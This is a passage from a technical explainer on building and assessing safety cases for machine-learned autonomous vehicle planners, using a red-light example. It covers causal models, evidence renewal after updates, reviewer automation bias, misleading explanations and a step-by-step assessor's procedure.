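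The last defeater is the most serious for this claim. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the system and its environment to make such gaps easier to find. A simple causal model of a junction has arrows from the traffic signals to everything they influence. When the light ahead turns red, the car in front stops, crossing traffic starts to move and pedestrians step into the road. The planner could use any of these cues instead of the light.

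If the simulator always included crossing traffic at red lights, a planner that braked only for crossing traffic would pass all 598 trials. It might then run a red light when the junction is empty. The evidence so far strongly supports the claim that the planner does not stop because the car ahead stops, but gives weaker support to the claim that it stops because of the light. To test the second claim, the engineer needs trials with a red light and nothing else to stop for, and trials with a green light in which pedestrians wait at the kerb and cars wait on the side road.

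Burton and colleagues accept that complex systems and environments always leave some uncertainty, and they recommend revisiting the argument repeatedly to expose its weaknesses.

### What to renew after an update

A software update can make a good safety argument out of date, because the argument describes the previous version. Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases to prevent this. Each claim links to the latest evidence, and when the vehicle changes, the affected parts of the argument are flagged automatically. If data from the road show that a claim is no longer true, the company may have to ground the fleet while it finds the cause.

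The table shows what the engineer would have to do for the red-light argument.

| Evidence | If the planner changes | If only the monitor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop trials | Rerun all of them | Keep |
| Edited recordings | Check the images are still suitable and rerun the planner | Keep |
| Feature labels and interventions | Start again | Keep |
| Test-track trials | Repeat a sample | Keep |
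| Monitor's ability to read lights | Keep | Repeat |
| Joint failures of planner and monitor | Repeat | Repeat |

Feature evidence is the least durable. After retraining, the feature that responded to red lights may respond to something else, or the planner may stop using it. An automatic link can fetch the new activations, but a person still has to check what they represent. New cameras would require that person to reconsider every row, because they change the inputs to both the planner and the simulator.

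Reusing the same test scenes also lets developers study the failures and train the next version on those junctions, so the model may pass without having improved elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the verification data tend to work around particular examples. The engineer should therefore keep some junctions hidden from developers and replace any they have seen.

### The reader is part of the evidence

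People decide which edited images are realistic, what a feature represents and whether an explanation is convincing, and their mistakes can enter the safety case. Whenever the vehicle's safety relies on human oversight, Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The same bias could affect people reviewing explanations.

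Ward and Habli cite research on other kinds of model. In work by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations gave users enough insight to improve a model. But Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that explanations can mislead people even when they closely reproduce a model's outputs. One reason is that quite different explanations can match the same outputs equally well. Another is that a match doesn't establish what caused the outputs.

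Neither those two studies nor Omeiza's experiment nor the UniDrive comparison tested autonomous driving engineers, so they can't show whether the readable displays in a safety case would help an engineer find a fault or make her overlook it.

A company could test this by planting a known fault in some versions of the planner, such as copying the car ahead at red lights, and asking its own engineers to decide which versions are faulty. The results below are illustrative, and each row covers 100 reviews of faulty planners and 100 of sound ones.

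| What the engineer receives | Faulty planners detected | Sound planners accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Video and logs | 60 | 75 |
| Video, logs and a faithful explanation | 80 | 78 |
| Video, logs and a plausible but false explanation | 35 | 80 |

The third row matters because false explanations occur. Here engineers detect 20 more faults with a faithful explanation and 25 fewer with a false one, so explanations would help them to detect more faults overall only if fewer than 44% of the explanations were false. An experiment that used only faithful explanations would miss this danger.

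Checking whether an engineer can use a display to predict the vehicle's behaviour takes less effort. AMLAS includes a similar example, in which clinicians see the tissue map from an eye scan without the diagnosis, to test whether they can interpret it. The engineer could look at the vehicle's detected objects and forecasts, with the planned path hidden, and predict whether it will stop. If she predicts no better with the display than from watching the video, the display probably isn't helping her understand the planner. Good predictions would still not prove that the display is faithful to the planner, because she may know how a sensible driver would behave.

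### An assessor's procedure

An assessor has to judge someone else's safety argument, often as a release date approaches. Two 2026 papers from SAE, the automotive engineering society, present methods for doing this.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim in two ways. Procedural support means that the company has specified a suitable process, and implementation support means that it can show it followed the process. The status of the evidence is assessed separately. For example, a company might have an excellent rule that developers must not see the test junctions, but an access log showing that they opened the files last month. It would score high on procedural support and low on implementation support. Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for a company's internal decisions and say that their method is not conclusive on its own.

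Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, compares a company's arguments with safety cases that others have reviewed, then examines the quality of the evidence. He has used the method on cases from several developers of autonomous vehicles. The comparison is a quick way to find missing arguments, but it won't reveal a defeater that is also missing from the reference case. For example, few reference cases are likely to cover the possibility that a planner copies the car ahead at a red light.

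For evidence from inside a model, an assessor can combine these ideas with the causal models that Burton and colleagues recommend:

1. Check the claim. It should name the behaviour, the operational design domain, the software version and the acceptable failure rate. "The model understands traffic lights" names none of them.
2. Check that the method could expose a false claim. The assessor can ask the company to run the same tests on a planner built to copy the car ahead. If that planner passes, the tests are worthless for this claim.
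3. Check the result. He should replay a random sample of trials, recalculate the figures and ask for every discarded run. The engineer's four awkward scenes should be in the file, with her reasons for dismissing each one.
4. Check the coverage. He should draw his own causal model before he sees the company's, then count the trials for each combination that matters. In the red-light case he would soon find the 20 wet approaches and the missing empty junctions.
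5. Check independence, including his own. He should find out who chose the scenes, who labelled the features, who built the monitor and who will pay for his next assessment.

AMLAS calls for more independence as the model becomes more critical, from separate data to separate teams or organisations. A colleague from another team may be enough to assess a minor parking function. For a driverless vehicle at a junction, the assessor should come from outside the company and choose some of the test scenes.

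On the evidence in this example, he could accept a narrower claim than the engineer proposed. With no failures in 279 dry approaches in each set, the tested version runs fewer than about 1.1% of red lights in simulated dry daylight when no car ahead is stopping. He should not accept the claim about wet roads until she has more trials, or the claim that the light itself makes the vehicle stop until the vehicle has stopped at red lights at otherwise empty junctions.
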